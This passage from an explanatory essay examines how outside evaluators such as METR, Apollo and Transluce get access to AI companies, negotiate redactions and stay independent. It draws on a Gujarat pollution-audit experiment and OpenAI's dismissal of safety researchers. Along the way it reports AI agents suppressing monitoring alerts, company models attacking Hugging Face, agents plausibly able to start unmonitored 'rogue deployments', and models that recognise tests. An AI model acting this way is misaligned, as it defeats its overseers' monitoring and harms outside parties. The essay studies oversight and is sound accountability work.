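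Bonta also uses OpenAI's publications as evidence against it. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he cites the company's October disclosure that agents inside it had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, and research it published a month later, which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. If candid reports lead to lawsuits, companies may write fewer of them. But Bonta also accuses OpenAI of hiding things, so publishing less would not necessarily protect a company from lawsuits. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a similar demand for openness from a coalition of 15 states.

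California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 violations, the penalty would be $200,000 per defendant, which is trivial for OpenAI, so the order and the loss of profits matter much more. No court has ruled on these allegations. If the state wins on its first claim, companies could be liable for misleading safety statements, and readers would have more reason to believe what companies publish.

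### Which companies get checked

The main faults that METR found in Anthropic's reports made the models look safer or less capable than the evidence justified. That alone doesn't show that Anthropic slanted its reports, because when a company argues that risk is low, most of its mistakes will exaggerate safety, and a reviewer looking for holes in the argument will find those mistakes first. Outsiders checking other claims have differed from companies in both directions. Irregular's hacking tests made GPT-6.2 Astra look less dangerous than OpenAI's rating did, while Sequitur Research's biology tests made it look more dangerous.

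METR has agreed with Anthropic's conclusions about catastrophic risk, but it has often needed evidence that was not part of the company's argument. In 2025 it cited Opus 4's limited abilities, in March 2026 weeks of public use, and in May its own tests. Limited abilities will offer less reassurance as models improve, and an unreleased model has no record of public use. METR's agreement that past models were safe is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic's next report will be right.

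These five reviews are even weaker evidence about other companies, because they all concern Anthropic. Outsiders have looked hardest at the companies that were probably already the most careful. METR's wider assessment of AI agents in early 2026 covered only Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which also hold the top four places in the Future of Life Institute's index for that year. The five companies with the lowest grades, including xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, did not take part, either because they declined or because METR never asked them.

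Outside reviewers don't check everything, even at companies that agree to be reviewed. METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report about automated research, but not the two sections on chemical and biological weapons. METR says it lacks the expertise to assess such weapons, so the omission wasn't simply Anthropic's choice. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review, but it had let METR say publicly that the work was under way, so people would have noticed if no review had appeared.

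Voluntary checking can also make the more open company look worse. Anyone can read about Anthropic's badly designed survey and its doubtful answer on training pressure because Anthropic published its arguments and let METR examine them. Readers have no comparable list of mistakes for a company that publishes no risk report, and may wrongly conclude that it made fewer.

Even if a company refuses all outside checks, researchers can test its public models, and victims can report an attack, as Hugging Face did before OpenAI knew its own agents were involved. But neither group can easily see how the company trains its models or uses them internally. If the company doesn't monitor its own tests, the victims of an attack by its models may be the first to learn of a problem.

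## What outside evaluators are allowed to see and publish

Outsiders usually need a company's permission to find out how it trains its models or uses them internally. METR began with very little access and did not describe its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude as audits. It said it could not reliably judge the dangers of GPT-4 without testing the final version OpenAI was launching and doing its own fine-tuning. METR also tried to dispel a belief that it officially oversaw all the labs and would tell people if anything really alarming happened.

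By October 2026, six METR employees had office space at Anthropic and could see roughly what the company's own risk assessors see. They can support much stronger claims than METR could make about GPT-4, but Anthropic can still remove evidence from what they publish.

### What each level of access can support

At the lowest level of access, an evaluator uses a model that is already public. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists METR's assessments of DeepSeek models and Alibaba's Qwen models as having "No company involvement". Testing a public model can show that it has a dangerous ability or that its safeguards fail. Finding nothing is weaker evidence, because refusals may hide an ability. Public testing also can't rule out that the company has a more dangerous model in house.

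The next level is early access to a model, often in a form the public never gets. METR (2026) received the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol for its test in June 2026, along with a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual refusals) and the model's raw chain of thought. OpenAI also supplied a guide to setting up its Codex harness and answered questions about its safety claims. An evaluator with this access can get a better estimate of the most a model can do, and can warn people before the release.

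Outside evaluators often get only a short time with a model before its release. Some get less than a week and others more than 20 working days. With more time, they can design their own tests, find out why a run failed and try again, but the company has to spare staff to help them and may have to delay its launch.

OpenAI's communications and legal team also had to review and approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR disclosed this at the top of the post, so readers know that OpenAI could have changed the text, but not whether it did.

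An evaluator who sees internal documents and talks to staff can check a company's argument as well as its model. For example, when METR asked Anthropic about pressure on the chain of thought, the company found that its first answer was wrong. In March 2026, METR read the unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed Anthropic's redactions against four criteria, including their scope. Readers couldn't see the redacted passages, but they had an outside opinion on whether Anthropic had good reason to remove them. This kind of review is limited because the company chooses most of the documents and writes the answers.

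For its May *Progress Report* (2026), METR tested the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and studied private information about how staff used them. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people knowing. Nobody could have reached that conclusion by testing only public models, because it depends on what the agents can access inside the company and who is monitoring them.

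According to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company could then approve the non-public evidence that METR would publish. METR stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions apart from the removals noted in the public report. This assurance is useful, but it comes from the only outside body that saw the full evidence.

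Embedded evaluators work inside the company and can look for evidence that nobody thought to send them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites the attack on Hugging Face as a problem that tests of a finished model come too late to catch. Apollo adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model and how staff respond to an alarm. Only someone inside can compare those procedures with what the company has published.

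Embedding also helps with models that recognise tests, because an evaluator who can read records of a model's ordinary work inside the company doesn't have to rely on how the model behaves in an artificial scenario. But even an embedded evaluator can only vouch for the systems and months the assessment covered.

### The pilot inside OpenAI

METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's agent monitoring from 21 July to 11 August 2026, as a trial of embedding outside evaluators in the company. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two researchers could read internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and they worked on company devices that never left the building.

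OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that METR and Redwood found in its production safeguards, but the two evaluators had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary because the evaluators had agreed to publish nothing more detailed. OpenAI could also redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose whether it had done so.

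An attacker could use the details in such a report, and a future model might learn them in training, so there is good reason to keep it private. Hiding the fact that something was redacted is harder to justify, because disclosing it would rarely help an attacker. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

### How the terms changed in October

Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports, citing two people familiar with the talks, that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control in private negotiations over what evaluators could publish. One of those people said Anthropic's position seemed to have changed by 8 October.

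Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators while they learned how its models operated. New evaluators may well make more mistakes, but Anthropic could address those by commenting on a draft. A right of approval also lets it block a report that contains no mistakes. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

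On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and prompt publication, and that evaluators disclose limits on their access and any redactions. The next day, Anthropic announced three tiers of access. According to Reuters, evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, but Anthropic can make redactions, which the evaluators may challenge in public. Those in the top tier get access much like an employee's, with publication rights similar to the middle tier's.

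Anthropic placed only METR in the top tier, but even METR couldn't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions.

SecureBio started in the lowest tier, with a review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. The outside evaluator for biological weapons, which METR doesn't review, therefore needed Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review.

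OpenAI signed its four agreements on 16 November. The table compares the main 2026 arrangements whose detailed terms are public, including METR's separate study of research speed at Anthropic. A dash means that no figure is public.

| Evaluator and company | Staff | Duration | What they can see | Staff interviews | Redaction right | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at four companies | — | 16 February to 16 March | Internal models, private information about their use | Written questionnaire | Companies approve private evidence | Public report in May |
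| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | 2 | 21 July to 11 August | Code and documentation | Some technical staff | Yes, and evaluators can't disclose its use | Summary of a 61-page report |
| METR on research speed at Anthropic | About 2.5 full-time | 12 August to 29 October | Training, computing and test data | About 15 | Any non-public information, but METR can disclose its use | Public report on 5 November |
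| METR in Anthropic's top tier | 6 | Announced 15 October | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessors see | Yes | Narrow, and METR can challenge it publicly | No approval needed |
| Apollo at OpenAI | 6 | Four months | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring | Pre-approved staff | Confidential information | Two public reports |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI approves them | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, some alignment tests and transcripts | None in the announced terms | Non-public information | Public report on released models only |

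METR's new work at OpenAI covers the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far. According to the terms thezvi quotes, METR can sample from checkpoints and read records of training, tests and monitoring, and it sets its own priorities within the agreed limits. It will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. METR and OpenAI have also preliminarily agreed on another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

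Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to make the models safer, though it also plans to publish some of what it learns. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may be useful to OpenAI, but the public shouldn't count on it as a check on the company.

### Attestation and approved staff

Apollo will assess four claims about OpenAI's models: that training did not encourage them to subvert OpenAI's intentions, that demanding tests don't bring out such behaviour, that the models haven't tried it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. An employee who helped train a model might know something relevant to any of these claims.

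Under the terms that thezvi quotes, Apollo can't publish information from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it (an "attestation") or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer tells an Apollo researcher that a monitor was switched off for two days of training. Apollo could publish this if it found the gap in the monitor's records or OpenAI attested to it. If Apollo found no gap and OpenAI declined to attest, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions, but could not repeat what the engineer had said.

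An official attestation has some advantages over an employee's informal remark. Employees can be wrong, and an attestation commits the company, so OpenAI can't blame an employee's mistake if the statement turns out to be false. But the rule also gives the company control over testimony that might embarrass it. Only a few people may know about a particular problem, so asking for an attestation could reveal which employee had talked, and employees who realise this may say less.

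OpenAI also keeps a whitelist of employees Apollo can talk to freely. If anyone else approaches the embedded team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR. An employee with a serious concern would probably hesitate to raise it under that rule.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four had access to Slack, OpenAI's internal chat service. She thinks interviews matter because employees can point out what outsiders are missing.

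Internal chat could also show when staff first noticed a problem and what their managers did about it. Official documents often leave this out because people write them after they know which details will look bad. Chat records also contain personal matters and legal advice, which may justify limiting searches to certain channels or subjects but do not justify excluding evaluators from chat altogether.

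OpenAI replied that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors could ask to talk to people who weren't on the whitelist, and that it had a process for providing statements about what they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's assurance work, said assessors were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

### Altman's pledge of employee-like access

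Critics say that, because of these limits, OpenAI fell short of the "employee-like access" that Altman promised on 12 September. thezvi notes that OpenAI announced the November programme as fulfilling the White House accord, without mentioning Altman's much stronger pledge.

Transluce, one of OpenAI's own assessors, supports the critics' factual claims. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access "is not comparable to" that of an employee. Transluce can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish a list of its requests, OpenAI's decisions and how those decisions affected its conclusions. If the two disagree, Transluce can complain to OpenAI's executives or to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

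OpenAI has not yet delivered the "employee-like" access Altman promised, although the pilots may lead to it. Few employees see everything, so OpenAI could fairly say that the promise never meant unlimited access, but ordinary employees can talk to their colleagues without asking permission and can read the company's chat. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the six-week pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but haven't settled the details.

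Anthropic has come closer to the same standard with METR, but its arrangement with its other evaluators is more limited. Tom's Guide reported in October that both companies still had considerable control over what outsiders could see and investigate.

### METR's study of research speed at Anthropic

METR's assessment of 5 November shows what an evaluator can learn from deep access and how little of the evidence may reach the public. METR asked whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, how much of any speedup came from using AI in its research, and whether anything would soon slow the pace of improvement. If AI greatly speeds up its own development, dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone has prepared for them.

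METR's staff did the work between 12 August and 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment from Anthropic but had free use of its models.

The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into a single number for each model. METR estimated that this number rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

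Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analysis choices, and was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that the lower figure may have arisen because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. A result of 1.1 would mean almost nothing had changed, so the confidence interval alone makes the finding look firmer than it is.

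METR allowed for this in its overall judgement. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that most of the staff who worked on the assessment thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

METR found it harder to identify the cause of the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's speed-up. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI mainly helped human researchers and did not yet replace them, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

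Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates of their productivity. In informal polls on Slack, users of the company's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, that was double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Employees answered them quickly, and one person can work much faster without speeding up the whole company, for example if everyone is waiting for the same computers.

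METR found no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that finding because its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists other reasons for caution. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. But progress could accelerate further as Anthropic automates more of its research.

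### Comparing METR's figures with Anthropic's

Anthropic had published similar estimates. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave an acceleration of 1.7, compared with METR's 1.9. METR said its figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October, under the codenames Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The internal models made it much harder to argue that progress had not sped up. As thezvi points out, somebody who looked only at the public models could argue that it had not, apart from one jump with Mythos.

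A more serious difference concerned Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of research. Brinsa reports that the private version also gave a central estimate of the speedup, just below a factor of two, and said it was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

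METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The public statement agreed with Anthropic's central estimate, so it wasn't false, but it left out the company's doubt about whether the acceleration had passed two, roughly the level of its early-warning threshold. Only a reader who had seen both versions could have noticed the omission.

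The threshold compares the speed of progress with and without AI, so METR's year-on-year figures don't settle whether Anthropic had crossed it. As a rough calculation, if Anthropic's pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have risen to 1.2 times the old rate. AI would then have made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been (2 divided by 1.2), which is below the threshold. If the pace tripled, the same calculation gives 2.1, which is above it. Any help that AI was already giving before October 2025 would raise both figures. METR's claim that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold is therefore reasonable, but open to some doubt.

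### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's November report. METR says it could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. According to thezvi, the material it removed included the analysis of possible obstacles to further progress.

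METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether METR's findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the information they protected.

METR also says that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine them. This makes the redactions a bigger problem. If a document plainly showed that Anthropic's research had doubled in speed, readers would lose little by relying on METR's description of it. But when experts who have seen the evidence are unsure what it means, other experts might reach a different conclusion, and they can't examine what was redacted. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

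Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, he argued that explaining exactly what drove the speed-up would give others "a roadmap" for going faster and increase the risks. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision but said it was still weighing the pros and cons. He promised that the company would publish its own analysis, including where it stood against its safety policy.

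The assessment began before Anthropic agreed to embedded evaluators, and McCandlish described the two as separate. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the November report, but it says redactions in its new top tier must be narrow. The November report therefore can't show how the new terms will work in practice, and METR's first report under them will be a better test.

### Trade secrets and public checking

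McCandlish's argument has some merit. A method that lets one company improve its models twice as fast could help every rival do the same, including those with weaker safeguards. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that some information could help malicious users. Anthropic's answer is to show evaluators what it can't publish and let them share reasoned conclusions.

But Anthropic would have wanted to keep the same evidence secret even if publishing it endangered no one. It was preparing to go public, and a faster research method is worth a lot of money. Outsiders can't tell how many of the redactions protected the public and how many protected only Anthropic's lead. METR could help by sorting the redactions into those two groups, at least where that wouldn't reveal the secret.

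Companies also worry that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals. Reuters reports that companies discussed having their own employees observe embedded teams and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Barring evaluators from working at two companies would reduce the risk of a leak, and if the ban applied to individual researchers, METR could still send separate teams to Anthropic and OpenAI. If it applied to whole organisations, it would waste scarce experts and prevent useful comparisons between companies. Having employees observe the teams could do more harm, because staff are less likely to be frank when a colleague is in the room.

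The case for secrecy is strongest for instructions that somebody could use, such as how to evade a monitor or speed up training. An evaluator can often publish its conclusion without the instructions. For example, METR could say that it found no shortage of computing power likely to slow Anthropic down, without revealing how much the company had. Readers would have less to check, but they could still compare the conclusion with Anthropic's statements and later events.

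When a company must remove something from a report, readers can better judge how far to trust the conclusions if the evaluator is allowed to say so. Readers of METR's November report know that Anthropic removed most of the best evidence, so they can give its conclusions less weight. Readers of the summary from the July pilot don't know whether OpenAI removed anything. Apollo's agreement rules out redactions that OpenAI wants simply because a finding is unfavourable. OpenAI could still remove confidential evidence behind such a finding, making the finding easier to dismiss.

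Under Transluce's agreement, the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee will receive the unredacted report, so OpenAI's managers can't hide embarrassing passages from it. But the committee is part of OpenAI's governance, and the public would still have to trust it to act.

The same agreement forbids Transluce to publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though Transluce's staff will test at least one. This goes further than removing trade secrets, because it keeps Transluce's conclusions private as well as its evidence. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased at the time. If Transluce found signs that another internal model might do something similar, it could tell the committee but could not warn the companies at risk.

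## Whether evaluators can stay independent of the companies they assess

OpenAI must also approve the staff Transluce sends. An evaluator working on such terms may control every word of its report and still want to keep the company happy. A company can influence an evaluator by choosing it, paying it, hiring its staff, buying it or ending its access. It may also have influence without doing anything, because people on both sides are often friends or former colleagues. Fixing one of these problems may not fix the others. An evaluator that refuses a company's money, for example, still needs access to its models.

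Nobody has measured how much these pressures distort AI evaluations. The best evidence on how such pressures work comes from factories in western India, where economists changed how auditors were chosen and paid.

### The pollution-audit experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to get a yearly audit. The auditor visits three times, measures emissions and reports to the state regulator. The factory chooses the auditor and pays the bill. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative on all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly put about half the plants into a new system for two years, with four changes:

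- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant couldn't shop for a lenient one.
- A central fund paid a flat fee of 45,000 rupees per audit. Plants in the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average, although a proper audit of a textile factory, the commonest type in the study, cost about 40,000.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
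- In the second year, an auditor's pay depended on how closely the readings matched those repeats. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The researchers also repeated measurements at plants in the old system, without warning the auditors. Those auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For fine particles from boilers, they reported 7% of plants as over the limit, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% were. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings for this pollutant were just below the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat measurements.

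In the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, which reduced such reports to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked in both systems at once and reported more pollution at plants in the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of this gap, and capping their readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator saving its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. In the year before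 the study, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants. Accurate reports probably changed the plants' behaviour because the regulator could punish the plants, whereas there is rarely anyone who can punish an AI company over a report on its models.

The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that accuracy pay helped on its own. But Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. If plants could still choose their auditors, for instance, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with repeat measurements.

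Auditors in Gujarat misreported on a large scale despite the formal safeguards already in place. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports.

The Gujarat experiment shows that the way evaluators get work and pay can greatly change what they report, even when the evaluators stay the same. It doesn't show that AI evaluators are dishonest. Many of the Gujarat auditors charged less than the measurements would have cost, so they can't have done all the work, and nobody has accused METR or Apollo of anything similar. A pollution reading also has a right answer that a second team can check with the same equipment, whereas experts may disagree about whether a model is hiding its intentions.

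### Who chooses the evaluator

AI companies still choose their own evaluators, as Gujarat's factories did. The AI companies have good reasons to vet outsiders who will see valuable secrets. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they got nothing sensitive. OpenAI can screen Transluce's embedded staff for security and confidentiality problems and for conflicts of interest. Screening for conflicts might make the team more independent. But a company that can reject individual researchers can also keep out those known for harsh reports.

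A lottery like Gujarat's would be hard to run. Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes government-licensed evaluators, told NPR that the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide. Fewer still can test any one subject, such as biological weapons, and a random draw from two candidates would be a weak safeguard.

Choosing its evaluator also helps a company set the terms of the evaluation. SecureBio agreed to test GPT-6 Astra in five business days and got four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions of an evaluation, an independent assessment often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that companies "can almost dictate terms". An evaluator can turn down a rushed job, but the company may then find a less demanding evaluator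 or release the model without the test. Low fees had a similar effect in Gujarat, where auditors skipped measurements they couldn't afford to take. Unlike those auditors, SecureBio published what had happened, so readers know how little time it had.

### Who pays

METR has gone furthest in refusing companies' money. It took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the attack on Hugging Face, and it refuses donations made or directed by employees of the leading AI companies. In August 2026 it announced roughly $71 million in commitments, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024, according to CNBC (2026).

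METR's funding rule was once less strict. METR's founder, writing as elizabethbarnes, said in an undated post in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI labs, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and these donations stayed below half of its funding. She added that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". Tightening the rule presumably cost METR some money, which makes the change more convincing than a general statement about valuing independence.

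METR still uses a significant amount of free computing from the companies it assesses. Adan and colleagues consider a philanthropic grant to be under an evaluator's control while it lasts, but company credits to be only partly so. METR has disclosed that free use of products and work with non-public models give it an incentive to maintain "a cordial relationship with AI companies". It could probably now pay for more of its use of public models, but only the developer can give it access to unreleased ones.

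Donors can have preferences too. METR's donors include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the UK AI Security Institute, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. People who fund research on whether humans could lose control of AI are likely to be worried about it already, so an evaluator that kept finding little danger might struggle to raise more money. METR doesn't appear to have given in to such pressure in its reviews of Anthropic, where it has repeatedly agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low.

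Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be "fairly compensated for their work" and that the field should model itself on larger, well-established industries. Fees could support many more evaluators than donations can, and an evaluator with dozens of paying clients could afford to lose one. But only a handful of companies currently build the most advanced models, so losing one client would seriously hurt an evaluator's finances. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor with an unfavourable report has to ask, "Is my business going to dry up?"

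Credit rating is an established industry in which the company being assessed often pays the assessor. Duflo and colleagues cite a study that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. This suggests that the hope of future business may influence an evaluator more than the fee for a single report.

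Accenture has two business relationships with Anthropic that could affect its independence as an evaluator. Anthropic pays the consulting firm directly for embedded evaluators from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business. Another part of Accenture works with Anthropic to get businesses to adopt Anthropic's AI tools. NPR found that neither company's press release about the evaluators addressed this potential conflict. Accenture is big enough to survive losing the evaluation contract, but a damning report could also endanger its work promoting Anthropic's tools. American law restricts which other services a financial auditor can sell to a company it audits, but no equivalent rule applies to AI evaluators.

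Anthropic has acknowledged that paying its own evaluator isn't ideal. It says it funds Accenture directly because the work is urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources.

### Takeovers, jobs and friendships

A company can also end an evaluator's independence by buying it. thezvi relays a report by The Information, a technology news outlet, that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable if it wasn't acquired. If the report is right, the refusal is good evidence that Goodfire cares about more than money. But even a declined offer of that size can create a conflict of interest, because the evaluator's owners now know how much the company they are studying might pay them later. This matters less while Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers than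 it would if the public relied on Goodfire as a check.

METR is a nonprofit without shareholders, so nobody can buy it in the same way, but a company can hire its researchers one by one. An evaluator who hopes to work at OpenAI next year has a reason not to annoy the people who would hire them. The usual remedy is a cooling-off period, during which people who have assessed a company can't take a job there, or people who have left a company can't assess it. Transluce's announced terms for its OpenAI pilot include no such period. A strict rule would make it harder for METR, which has fewer than 50 full-time staff, to find evaluators, because many of the people who know how to study these models have worked at the companies or may want to.

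Personal ties between evaluators and AI companies are harder to regulate than employment ties. METR disclosed that some staff and collaborators on one of its projects "have close personal relationships with AI company staff". It also works out of Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some employees of AI labs. METR has since adopted a conflict-of-interest policy, under which it weighs the skills it needs against the potential for bias and promises to disclose any conflicts it can't remove. Disclosure lets readers treat a report with more caution, but they can't work out how much more is warranted.

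Some auditing researchers think that people closely involved with a client can't stay impartial even if they try. The Gujarat results are some evidence against this, because the same audit firms reported much more truthfully when their incentives changed. But those auditors must often have known that their reports were false. An AI researcher who accepts a friend's explanation of an odd result may sincerely believe it, so paying that researcher for accuracy wouldn't help much. It would probably help to have the same evidence checked by a colleague who isn't a friend of the person who gave the explanation.

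### The dismissals at OpenAI

An embedded evaluator also depends on employees who are willing to talk. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak say the company cited their contact with outside safety organisations as the reason.

Balesni had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to such organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies.

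Korbak was the main technical contact for METR and Redwood during their investigation of the same attack. He says OpenAI told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his reply that "talking to METR was my job". He believes OpenAI really fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

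Wang, by contrast, says OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She says she had needed the inbox for her work and couldn't get the IT department to remove her access afterwards.

OpenAI says an internal investigation found that all three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told NPR that they had done so more than once, and not only in work with an outside evaluation group. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders say the breach went beyond what the three had described in a public letter. They deny that OpenAI has ever fired anyone for raising concerns, and say the company generally keeps employment matters private. METR declined to comment.

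The public evidence can't settle who is right. Korbak's job was to give METR information, so he and OpenAI could honestly disagree about where the limit was. OpenAI may also have strong evidence about its former employees that it can't fairly publish. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, is sympathetic to the three but accepts that the company's first description could fit anything from a pretext to a dismissal it had no choice but to make.

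Balesni and Korbak worried that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to withdraw from its work with METR, but it didn't. METR published its findings on OpenAI's monitoring system on 22 October, and OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November.

The effect on other employees may be more serious. Balesni said former colleagues feared the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. Even if OpenAI had good reasons for all three dismissals, staff who don't know the reasons can't tell how much they can safely say to an evaluator, and many will say less.

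In their letter, the three asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". OpenAI's leaders said they strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. Mowshowitz notes that the company would have said so whether or not it meant it, and considers clear rules an early test. Apollo's list of approved staff clarifies the position of only some employees.

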